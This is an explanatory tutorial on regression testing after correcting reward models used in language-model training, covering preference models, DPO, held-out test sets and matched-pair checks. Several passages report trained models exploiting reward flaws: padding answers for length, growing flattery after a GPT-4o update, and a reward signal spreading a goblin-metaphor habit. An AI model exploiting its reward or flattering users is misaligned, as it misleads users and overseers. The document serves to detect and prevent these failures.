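# Regression testing when correcting a learned training objective

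## Learned objectives, how they are corrected, and what counts as a regression

A large language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers. Developers usually then have it write responses, rate them with a scoring system, and train the model to make the highly rated ones more likely. A checker can rate arithmetic or code, but none exists for tact, honesty or a well-judged refusal, so developers fit a second model to human judgments and train the first against its scores. Those scores are a learned objective, and they can favour the wrong thing, such as length or flattery. When that happens, developers correct the objective and train again. Regression testing in this setting means checking that the correction has not damaged preferences or behaviour that were sound before it.

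### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers start with a set of comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardBench 2* that automated labels, including another language model's judgments, can replace human ones. Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, which scores each response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the reward model as usually being a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together.

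The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links the numbers to the labels. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a labeller prefers A. The training loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeller's actual choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to minimise the average loss over all comparisons.

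The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy under the training objective described below. If a response scored 2.0 under the old version of a reward model and scores 1.4 under the new one, a tester therefore can't interpret the drop without knowing how the scores of other responses to the same prompt changed.

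### Training a policy against the scores

The policy is the language model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Developers could simply push it towards whatever scores highest, but a reward model is accurate only on responses resembling those it learned from. So they add a penalty for straying from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood when this stage of training began. Training then tries to maximise

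average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy is from the reference policy. It is the average, over responses the policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, preserves variety, and prevents collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

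This problem has an exact solution. For any one prompt,

optimum(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where y is a response and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The derivation is short. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a quantity to minimise: the average of log(policy(y)/reference(y)) − r(y)/β. The two terms combine into the logarithm of policy(y) over reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Dividing that last product by Z makes it a proper probability distribution and shifts the total only by log Z, which does not depend on the policy. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two are identical.

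In words: the best policy starts from what the reference model would have written and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A response that the reference never produces stays at zero whatever its score. A small β makes the factors extreme. Take a prompt with just three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
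|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 28% | 7% |
| B | 30% | 2 | 38% | 27% |
| C | 10% | 3 | 34% | 66% |

Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward, an equivalence that *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes in its general form. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies if one spreads its scores more widely. Retraining on human labels can easily change this spread.

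Real training by reinforcement learning only approaches this optimum, and it is expensive. A common substitute is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a fixed policy, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Because the language model doesn't change, a developer can test a new reward model in hours. Lamparth and colleagues used best-of-N this way, with 64 responses per prompt and five reward models, and called it a coarser proxy for full optimisation.

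How coarsely best-of-N approximates the trained model depends partly on rare responses. If the reference model writes a response once in 10,000 attempts, and that response scores 3 points above everything else, a sample of 64 will contain it about 0.6% of the time. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy would produce it about 4% of the time, so a flaw that almost never appears in best-of-N samples could appear regularly in the trained model's responses.

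### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the optimum also runs backwards. Given a policy and its reference, one can solve for the reward under which that policy would be optimal:

r(y) = β × log(policy(y)/reference(y)) + β × log Z

Rafailov and colleagues used this expression to build a training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They substituted it for the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. Since log Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, it cancels, and the loss depends only on the policy and the reference. Developers can then train the policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. The implicit reward is how much training has raised or lowered each response's probability.

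If training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, then at β = 0.1 the implicit rewards, leaving out the shared term, are +0.069 and −0.069, which gives the preferred response a Bradley-Terry probability of 0.53. A tester can still check such a model's preferences on any comparison, but needs the exact reference policy to do so. A developer who discards that checkpoint can no longer read the objective.

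The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Lambert writes that, as a side effect, training often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one faster, and that some researchers think the lost probability goes to responses that appear nowhere in the data. If they are right, comparisons like those in the training set are a poor way to detect the damage. How much this side effect matters in practice is not well known.

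### Kinds of correction

A correction is any change to a learned objective meant to remove one known flaw. Most of the examples here come from Lamparth and colleagues' survey of 30 published corrections, many of which target response length.

- Refitting on new comparisons, which means training the reward model again: Liu and colleagues (2025) added comparisons built by permuting prompts, so that features unrelated to the prompt would stop predicting the label.
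- Editing scores afterwards: Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a smooth curve of score against response length and subtract it.
- Adding a penalty: Papadatos and Freedman (2024) subtract a multiple of a flattery measure, which they take from the reward model's internal activations.
- Removing or reweighting one of several reward signals: OpenAI dropped a signal that had been favouring responses with goblins in them.
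- Recollecting preferences: Wang and colleagues (2024) gathered separate ratings for several attributes of each response, because reward models had been learning length as a proxy for helpfulness.

Corrections differ in how much else they change. Subtracting a curve from the reward model's scores moves each score by a known amount, so a developer can reverse the change. Refitting changes the weights of the whole reward model and may shift scores on prompts unrelated to the flaw. DPO has no scores to edit, so developers have to correct the comparisons or the loss. Park and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to the loss.

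After any kind of correction, developers normally have to retrain the policy, which means optimising it again against the corrected objective. Until they do, the deployed model behaves as before.

### What counts as a regression

The term "regression" comes from software engineering, where it means a feature that stops working after a change, often a bug fix. Regression testing means rerunning the old tests on the new version. For learned objectives, a regression is a sound preference or behaviour that was meant to stay but is lost after a correction.

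For example, Bu and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Lamparth and colleagues, tested two corrections for length bias. One balanced the lengths in the training comparisons, and the other split the reward model into a length part and a quality part. Both weakened the link between score and length, as intended, but they also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response, such as requests that need a full answer. The preference for longer answers was sound on those prompts, and nobody had meant to remove it.

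Many changes are not regressions under this definition. A length correction is meant to shorten responses, so shorter responses don't count. A fault that the old model already had is still a fault, but the correction did not cause it. Some results are hard to classify. The same two corrections lowered the reward models' overall agreement with human labels, but part of that agreement may have been with labellers who picked a response only because it was longer. Losing that part is an improvement, but the overall accuracy figure does not separate it from real damage.

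The analogy with software fails in two places, and both make testing harder. A programmer who patches one function can usually trace which other code calls it, but no part of a learned objective can be changed in isolation, however narrow the edit. If response C in the table owes its high score to padding, a developer might lower its reward from 3 to 2 and change nothing else. At β = 0.5, C's share then falls from 66% to 21%. Because the probabilities must sum to one, A and B gain in proportion to their previous shares, and B rises from 27% to 62%. If B is overconfident, the corrected policy gives overconfident answers more than twice as often. Lamparth and colleagues call the general pattern bias substitution, in which removing one bias leads the trained policy to exploit another.

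Regressions can also occur when an objective has several components. Wu and colleagues (2023) used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. When they gave relevance more weight, the outputs became shorter and the other two rewards fell.

In the best-documented case of a reward changing behavior outside the condition where it was applied, ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the signal tended to score outputs containing those words above outputs to the same problem without them. Training applied the signal only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions rose with that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

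Model-written text containing the habit had also entered the examples that later models learned to imitate, so OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it also had the habit. Correcting a signal meant for one personality therefore involved data and models well outside that personality.

The other weak point is the specification. Software tests compare a program with what someone has decided it should do, but a language model's intended behaviour is only partly written down. The comparisons record which response a labeller preferred but not why, so many different reward functions fit them equally well. Written guidance is of limited help. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of mental-health responses in which three psychiatrists used the same rubric and agreed only weakly (an intraclass correlation of 0.09 to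 0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Interviews showed that the disagreement came more from incompatible clinical frameworks than from carelessness.

Even a clear written rule does not catch regressions until someone turns it into a test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no release test for flattery when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, even though its Model Spec, a published statement of intended behaviour, discouraged it. Much of the behaviour that a correction can break is therefore behaviour nobody had listed, because it had never gone wrong.

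### The order of testing

Developers test each model as it becomes available. Before making the correction, they record how the current reward model ranks a fixed set of comparisons and how the current policy behaves, as a baseline. They need to do this early because a list of protected behaviours written after the results are in will tend to leave out whatever the correction broke.

Developers next test the corrected objective by scoring the same comparisons again. This takes little compute and can reveal a faulty correction before retraining. The later tests are still necessary after a good result, because reward models with identical rankings can produce different policies. So developers retrain, perhaps after a trial with best-of-N, and examine what the new policy writes. With DPO, these two stages merge because the objective and the policy are the same network.

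The last step is release, when the developer has to judge, from what they know about both, whether the repair is worth the losses. That judgment is much easier to defend if someone set the largest acceptable loss before seeing any results.

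## Choosing what must not change and building held-out preference sets

Suppose a reward model scores longer answers higher even when the extra words add nothing, and the policy has learned to pad its responses. The developer can choose among several corrections, but each could damage preferences unrelated to padding. Before choosing one, the developer lists the preferences that must not change and gathers labelled comparisons to test whether a correction preserves them. These comparisons form a held-out preference set, which nobody may use for training.

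### Writing the list of properties to preserve

Each entry on the list specifies a behaviour that is sound today, a test that would detect a regression in it, an owner, and the largest regression the owner will accept. The owner should be someone other than the engineer who wrote the correction, because that engineer has an incentive to accept regressions such as a two-point drop in correct refusals.

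Many of the entries come from the behaviour specification, but its rules are usually too broad to test directly. For example, a rule that the model should give complete answers has to be turned into comparisons, such as one between full instructions and instructions that omit a step. Writing these comparisons often reveals that nobody had decided how complete an answer must be.

Past incidents can add to the list of behaviours that must not change. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes fifteen versions of a social chat model built on Llama 3.1. Its developers tracked false refusals, preachy tone, emoji use and other features, and explained why they tracked each. At one point the model answered Hindi speakers in English, and the reward model favoured English responses to Hindi prompts. New training examples and extra preference pairs cut the failure rate from 75% to 1.5%. A later correction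 for length could undo that repair, so a test for replying in Hindi belongs on the list permanently. Incidents can also help developers set limits. In version 12, the reward model scored the new responses above the old ones on 70.7% of user prompts, but one of the two main engagement measures fell by 2.9%. The developers afterwards kept that win rate below 65%.

Known biases of reward models are a third place to look. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty. A reward model with this fault has no sound preference for honest hedging to protect, but the developer can still record its current score and require that the score not get worse. Fein and colleagues also give an order that a competent reward model should follow, which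 is easy to turn into tests: a direct correct answer should rank highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one.

### A test plan for the length correction

For the reward model that overvalues length, the list might lead to the plan below, shown with illustrative numbers. Each set's size is calculated from its limit, assuming that a correction changes the verdict on about one comparison in ten. Halving a limit requires about four times as many comparisons.

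| Slice | Comparisons | Owner | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The shorter answer is better | 400 | Reward modelling | Must gain at least 10 points |
| 2. The longer answer is better | 700 | Product | Lose at most 3 points |
| 3. Both answers have similar length | 1,600 | Reward modelling | Lose at most 2 points |
| 4. A correct answer, concise or padded, against a wrong one | 400 of each | Reward modelling | Concise and padded accuracy within 5 points |
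| 5. Harmful requests: refusal against compliance | 1,600 | Safety | Lose at most 2 points |
| 6. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones: answer against refusal | 1,600 | Safety | Lose at most 2 points |
| 7. A hedged correct answer against a confident wrong one | 700 | Factuality | Lose at most 3 points |
| 8. Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese | 700 in each | Language leads | Lose at most 3 points in each |

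Each slice has its own limit because an average can hide a large drop in one slice. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) applied the smooth-curve length correction of Huang and colleagues to the reward model FsfairX. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench, a public test, stayed at 71.3%, but accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on comparisons where the better response was more elaborately formatted and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% where it was plainer. The weakest slice may also matter more than the average for the trained model. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports that reward models' scores on their weaker categories tracked human ratings of the resulting policies better than their average scores did, though it compared only nine reward models.

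Slice 4 guards against overcorrection. Fein and colleagues used school maths problems and wrote three answers to each: a correct one averaging 171 words, a wrong one of about the same length, and a padded correct one of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model did better when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, did worse. The limit for this slice applies in both directions because length should make no difference when correctness is fixed.

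Annotators also like length, which makes slice 2 harder to label. On the hard prompts in LMArena's data, a rule that always picks the longer response agrees with people 59.8% of the time, slightly more often than one large reward model from Nvidia. Some of the "longer is better" labels will therefore reflect this bias, so a second group of annotators should check, for each comparison in the slice, that the request needs the additional content.

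Either slice 5 or slice 6 would be misleading alone, because a reward model that scored every refusal above every answer would get 100% on slice 5 and 0% on slice 6. A length correction pushes the model in this direction because refusals are short. One simple correction that Shinoda and colleagues tested subtracts 0.001 from the score for each character. If a refusal has 200 characters and a useful answer has 2,000, the answer loses 1.8 points of reward relative to the refusal, which is enough to turn an 86% preference for answering into an even split. The two slices share an owner so that nobody can meet one slice's limit by missing the other's.

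Other boundaries also need cases on both sides. A test for flattery should include users who are right, and a test for hedging should include questions with plain answers. Malik and colleagues cover both compliance and refusal in their safety items and stay conservative where users may disagree about the right response, which makes the labels cleaner. But a regression set also needs requests close to the boundary, because a small shift in scores will change those verdicts first.

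Slice 8 includes multiple languages because a per-character penalty affects scripts unequally. A Chinese answer uses far fewer characters than the same answer in Spanish, so the correction would be much weaker in Chinese.

### Splitting the data and removing duplicates

Developers should split preference data into training and held-out sets by prompt, keeping all comparisons on a prompt together, along with its paraphrases and any later turns of the same conversation. Splitting individual comparisons at random leaks information. MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, has 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts, or about two per prompt. If a developer held back a random fifth of them, about four in five test comparisons would share a prompt with one in training. The reward model could then do well by memorizing which kind of answer won on that prompt.

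The annotators need splitting too. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) distinguishes a split by text, which measures performance on new texts from familiar annotators, from a split by annotator, which measures performance on new people. Using both at once leaves fewer labels for training. If a developer holds out a fifth of the prompts and a fifth of the annotators, and annotators label prompts at random, 64% of the labels remain for training and only 4% are new in both respects. The other 32%, which are new in only one respect, are still useful for comparison. If accuracy on new prompts is much higher for familiar annotators than for new ones, the reward model has partly learned the habits of particular people, such as a few who nearly always choose the longer response.

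Some corrections also have to be fitted to data, and that data can't come from the test set. Lamparth and colleagues fitted their length corrections on one set of prompts and evaluated them on separate sets of 512 general and 807 maths prompts.

Even a careful split fails if test items reach the training data by another route. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Nathan Lambert found prompts from RewardBench, a public benchmark, in a preference dataset used to train some of the benchmark's highest-ranked reward models. Llama 3.1 405B had generated the prompts when given an empty chat template. Lambert's best guess was that Meta had trained the model on some of them. Of the 673 overlaps in the published breakdown, 530 were in maths and code and 63 were in refusals. Developers who add synthetic prompts to the training data therefore have to check them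 against the held-out set, even if nobody copied any test items.

The standard check looks for shared runs of words. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), by the team whose earlier dataset had the overlap, describes a workable method. The team removed duplicate comparisons across all sources, then removed every training item that shared a run of 13 tokens with a test prompt. A second pass looked for runs as short as five tokens and also searched the responses, but it found no further cases that the team judged to be real contamination.

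*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that reworded questions, fragments of solutions and synthetic text may remain after exact matches are removed. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, looked for signs of this in Skywork's own models. One public test asks for the answer letter to be repeated five times, which has no bearing on whether the answer is right. When Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters from 154 questions, the flagship model's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, and four related models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. Wang takes the gap as a sign of overfitting to the test but not as proof of contamination, and Lambert also cautions that sensitivity to such edits isn't conclusive. A similar experiment is easy to run on a private set by rewording a sample of the prompts and checking whether accuracy drops.

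Splitting the data cannot remove a quirk that every part shares. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) studied automatic improvements to the software around a model, and found large gains on held-out questions that came from an artefact present in the search, validation and test sets. Slice 4 could have the same problem if one language model writes all the padded answers, because its phrasing will distinguish them and a correction could learn to penalise that phrasing instead of length. The developer should have a different model, or people, write the padded answers for the test.

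### How accurate a reward model could be

People disagree about many comparisons, so no reward model can match every label. A model's expected accuracy is highest when it always picks the response that most people prefer. If a share m of people prefer that response, the model matches a random person's label with probability m, so the highest expected accuracy on a slice is the average of m over its comparisons.

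A developer can estimate the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy by asking several annotators about the same comparison. If a fraction m of annotators prefer the majority's choice, two random annotators agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². Suppose they agree on 70% of a slice. If every comparison were equally divisive, m and the ceiling would both be about 0.82. But annotators would also agree 70% of the time if they were unanimous on 40% of the comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and then the ceiling would be only 0.70. A reward model with 70% accuracy could therefore be 12 points below the ceiling or already at it. The developer can't tell these cases apart with two labels per comparison, but can with enough additional labels.

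Even with more labels, counting majorities can overestimate the ceiling. If five annotators choose at random, the larger camp contains 69% of them on average, so this method gives a ceiling of 69% when the true one is 50%. Predicting each annotator's choice from the other four fixes this, but it gives a slightly low estimate because four people don't perfectly represent everyone else. If 80% of people prefer the same response on every comparison, the method gives about 74%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses a similar safeguard, estimating the ceiling from half of the annotators and scoring the model against the other half. If a model then reliably scores above the ceiling, either the estimate is wrong or the test labels have leaked.

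In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare machine-made graphic designs, and estimated that the ceiling for predicting a single designer's choices was 74.1%. Their trained model reached 61.1%, which is nearly half of the attainable distance above chance. Permitted losses should also be judged against the ceiling. A three-point drop is a much larger share of the reward model's accuracy above chance on a slice with a ceiling of 75% than on one with a ceiling of 98%. For the length plan, collecting five labels on each of 300 random comparisons per slice would estimate each ceiling to within about five points.

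Annotators also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of human ratings. One person had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the dataset of harm ratings, people who contradicted themselves more tended to rate content as less harmful, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Such reversals could move many items between slices 5 and 6. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether this filtering leads to better reward models. A developer who filters annotators should at least settle on the rule before the correction, because changing it midway could create an apparent regression or hide a real one. Developers can measure the inconsistency by showing each annotator a few comparisons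 twice, some days apart and in reversed order.

### Keeping one set sealed

Each use of a test set makes it slightly less reliable. Suppose the developer tries ten corrections, and each truly loses 2.5 points on slice 3, where the limit is 2. Chance makes some look better than others. With 1,600 comparisons and independent errors, the best of the ten will appear to lose only about 1.3 points, so it will pass.

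*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates this selection effect from two others. The first is that repeated testing makes at least one false pass more likely. The second is that when one round's results shape the next round's candidates, the candidates start to fit the peculiarities of the test set. The usual adjustments for multiple tests don't cover this second effect, because they assume that the candidates are independent of the test data.

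They measured the damage from reusing the same test examples in a system that proposed changes to a classifier over 200 rounds. Under some existing methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. Their own method cut this to zero. It reveals to the system only which change, if any, was accepted, and it requires stronger evidence as the rounds go by. With one candidate per round and a 5% chance of error overall, the error allowance is 0.0125 for the first decision and about 0.00002 by the fifth round, after two acceptances. Reuse makes the data less reliable for a regression test in the same way, even though the test looks for losses rather than gains.

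There is evidence that choosing settings on the test data often does only modest harm. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and chose their settings either on the test data or on separate data. Choosing on the test data inflated the scores, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of models barely changed. However, they drew their candidates at random, so earlier results could not influence later candidates. A stable ranking is also little help when the decision depends on a fixed limit, because a half-point error can turn a failure into a pass.

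A practical solution is to build two sets with the same slices. The developer uses the working set freely and looks at individual errors. A keeper outside the team holds the other set sealed until the team has a single release candidate. For the length correction, using two sets doubles the 10,200 planned comparisons. The keeper should report one overall verdict, because separate pass-or-fail verdicts on eight slices have 256 possible combinations and reveal much more about the sealed set. If the candidate fails, the team goes back to the working set to find out why. The keeper logs each use of the sealed set and replaces it after a few uses.

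### When the responses go stale

A sealed set can still go out of date. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a reward model trained on comparisons collected up to late September 2024. Its accuracy was 72.5% on that month's batch and between 55.8% and 57.5% on three later ones. On comparisons from live, interactive conversations, it fell from 60.8% to roughly chance. A developer who kept testing on September's comparisons would still have measured 72.5%. Refitting with newer data restored the accuracy without hurting performance on old batches. The policy's responses were probably only part of what had changed, since the product and the conversations were changing too.

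This matters for the length example because the policy has been learning to pad its answers. If they averaged 200 words when the developer built slice 3 and average 450 today, the slice tests a kind of response the policy now rarely writes.

To keep the preference set current, the developer can draw recent prompts before each correction, sample perhaps eight responses to each from the current policy, and have annotators compare some of them. Pairing the longest response with the shortest will fill slices 1 and 2, and pairing responses of similar length will fill slice 3. The new comparisons should form a separate block, because mixing them with the old ones would make the results no longer comparable with earlier ones. If accuracy holds on the old block and drops on the new one, the reward model is out of date, and the correction may not be the cause.

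A targeted search can expose more faults with the same number of labels. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) takes a large pool of unlabelled prompts and selects the response pairs on which two reward models disagree most. Ranking ten reward models this way gave a substantially different order from conventional tests. Such pairs are good at exposing faults, but they are unusual by design, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to how often a fault occurs. They belong in the working set, in a separate block.

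Some rewards stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a reward for question answering against 25,600 of the policy's own answers in each training run, and the gap between reward and truth stayed flat throughout. So many checks were practical because the questions had an answer key. There is no answer key for whether an answer is too long, and human labels will be far fewer. These samples also come from the policy before the correction, and retraining will change its responses again.

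### Whose preferences to hold fixed

Some disagreement remains even after all the noise is removed. When asking about a medical symptom, one person wants two sentences and another wants the full reasoning, and both have good reasons. A majority label keeps only the larger group's choice, so a test built on such labels would count any move towards the smaller group's choice as a regression.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that majority voting can under-represent social groups, and that who is in the annotator pool affects the trained model's behaviour. As alternatives, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points to models of individual annotators and to simulated juries in which a developer explicitly sets each group's weight. But modelling annotators individually doesn't guarantee equal treatment. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that such methods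 are most accurate for annotators who agree with everyone else, and finds no significant benefit from having more labels from a given person.

A regression test should at least store each annotator's label and apply the limits to groups as well as to the total. If a group supplies a tenth of the labels and its score drops 20 points after the correction, the overall score drops only 2 points, and slice 3 would pass. Choosing which groups to check separately is a judgment about fairness that can't be derived from the data, so the owner should record the choice on the list with the reasons.

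The length plan also needs a ninth slice, for comparisons where consistent annotators disagree about length. Accuracy is the wrong measure for this slice because either answer is acceptable. The developer could instead require the reward model's probability for the longer response to stay within five percentage points of the share of people who chose it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60–40 split corresponds to a difference of 0.41 between the two responses' reward scores.

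Even if a reward model passes this test, the policy trained on it won't preserve the split. If the reference policy produces both versions equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy produces the majority's version 98% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this preference collapse and surveys remedies such as separate reward models for different groups or a reward that adapts to each user.

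Adapting to users is still difficult. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of responses that were both good in general, but only one met a particular user's stated needs. No reward model scored above 75.94% in any of the three subject areas. Most of the models had no information about the user, and the rejected responses were also rated somewhat less helpful in general, so the models may have chosen correctly in some pairs by judging general quality. A developer with a single reward model for everyone can't set a default length that satisfies both users who prefer brief answers and users who prefer detailed ones. The developer can require the default to match the majority's preference, and add comparisons in which the user explicitly asks for a brief or a detailed answer, with a strict limit on regressions in those comparisons.

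## Testing the corrected objective before any retraining

Suppose the developer has now corrected the reward model that overvalued length. The 10,200 comparisons in the length plan contain 20,400 responses, and scoring them with both the old and new reward models takes far less compute than retraining.

Besides cost, another reason to test the objective by itself is that a trained policy gives ambiguous evidence about its reward, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Bad behaviour may come from a wrong reward or from training that failed to optimise it, and a policy can behave well even when the reward is wrong. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks A first, C second and B last. The policy will learn to produce A, and the mistake will stay hidden until A is unavailable.

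### Building matched pairs

The developer first checks whether the correction has reduced the flaw. Long answers differ from short ones in ways other than length, so comparing the average scores of the two groups can't show this. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with sentiment. If the negative texts in a dataset also contain more typos, the difference in average scores includes the effect of the typos and could be large even for a reward model that ignores sentiment.

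A matched pair avoids this by holding everything except the feature as constant as possible. Developers usually make one by asking a language model to rewrite a response and change only its length, but the rewriter also changes other things. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 points for extra length and subtracts 0.5 for typos, and a short answer with typos scores 1.0. If the rewriter lengthens the answer and also fixes the typos, the result scores 1.9, so length appears to add 0.9 points, more than twice its true effect. If the rewriter instead shortens a long answer with typos, which scores 1.4, and fixes the typos, the result scores 1.5, so length appears to subtract 0.1 points.

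Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting twice. The developer has the rewriter turn the long rewrite back into a short answer, which is clean and scores 1.5. The difference between the two rewrites' scores is 1.9 − 1.5 = 0.4, and starting from the long answer gives the same result. Both answers being compared have been through the rewriter, so the side effects of rewriting cancel out.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two conditions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else. The first condition is hard to meet for length, because a rewriter often lengthens an answer by adding content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample pair about the benefits of exercise. The short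 answer mentions the heart, muscles and stress. The long one adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a reference to cortisol, so the answers differ in detail and jargon as well as length.

The developer should therefore read a sample of the pairs and measure other features, such as hedging and formatting, in both answers. The developer should also check the rewriting instructions. In the appendix to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the instruction for removing list structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. The mistake may be only in the appendix, but a rewriter that followed this instruction would leave the lists in place, and the test would compare two structured answers.

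Shortening long answers and lengthening short ones can give quite different average effects, and Reber and colleagues advise choosing whichever fits the question. Here the policy already pads its answers, so the developer mostly needs to know how shortening long answers changes the score.

### Why the target is the human rate

Bharadwaj and colleagues built 100 matched pairs for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They defined skew as the share of pairs in which a reward model prefers the version with more of the feature. Across four reward models, the average skew for length was 60.1%, while human judges preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs.

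The correction should bring the reward model's skew close to the human rate. A skew of zero would be too low, because the model would always choose the shorter answer, even in the third of pairs where people wanted the longer one. A skew of 50%, roughly what indifference to length would produce, is too high, because people disliked the padding. For list structure, the reward models' skew was 89.5%, but the human rate was about the same, so there was no excess to remove and aiming for 50% would cause a regression.

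The human rate is an estimate from the 89 length pairs that remained after Bharadwaj and colleagues removed ties and fully split votes. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 44%. Three people judged each pair. Their verdicts on individual pairs are even less reliable, because the published agreement rate of 71.9% implies that all three judges agreed on only 14 of the 89.

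A reward model could also prefer the longer answer as often as humans do, but in the wrong pairs. To detect this, Bharadwaj and colleagues report a miscalibration rate, the share of pairs in which the reward model disagrees with the human majority. Both measures take little compute, even for features that the correction was not meant to change. For the length correction, the developer should at least build pairs that differ in flattery, formatting and expressed confidence.

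### Comparing old and new scores

Matched pairs cover only the features the developer thought of. To look for damage elsewhere, the developer scores every comparison in the held-out preference set with both versions of the objective and counts the changed verdicts in each direction. Suppose 160 of the 1,600 comparisons in slice 3, where both answers have similar length, change their verdict. If 80 go from right to wrong and 80 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but reading the 80 losses may still reveal a pattern, such as a cluster of medical questions. If 96 go from right to wrong and 64 from wrong to right, accuracy drops by 2 points, which is the limit for this slice.

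Counting verdicts leaves out the size of the scores, which also affects the trained policy. Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so the developer should compare the spread of those scores before and after the correction, for example by their standard deviation around the prompt's average. If the correction shrinks every gap by 20%, retraining at β = 0.1 will have the effect that β = 0.125 had before, and the new policy will stay closer to the reference. Multiplying the new scores by 1.25, or lowering β to 0.08, would undo this.

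Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the scale of the reward model's scores before and after any correction. The developer should do this for each slice, because a single multiplier can't fix a change in scale that differs between slices. If the score gaps shrink only between refusals and compliant answers, the policy will have a weaker incentive to refuse harmful requests, even though the reward model still ranks every refusal correctly.

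### Distances between reward functions

Researchers have also tried to condense the whole comparison into one number. The best-known attempt is EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which Gleave and colleagues designed for agents that act over many steps. For a single response to a prompt, it takes two steps:

1. Subtract the prompt's average score from each score, which removes any constant added to that prompt.
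2. Compute the correlation ρ between the two reward models' centred scores over a chosen set of prompts and responses, and convert it with distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.98 gives 0.1, and a correlation of −1 gives the maximum, 1. In tasks with many steps, the first operation also has to remove potential shaping, a kind of bonus that changes the rewards along the way without changing which behaviour is best. Lamparth and colleagues note that in single-turn training, this shaping only adds a constant to each prompt's rewards.

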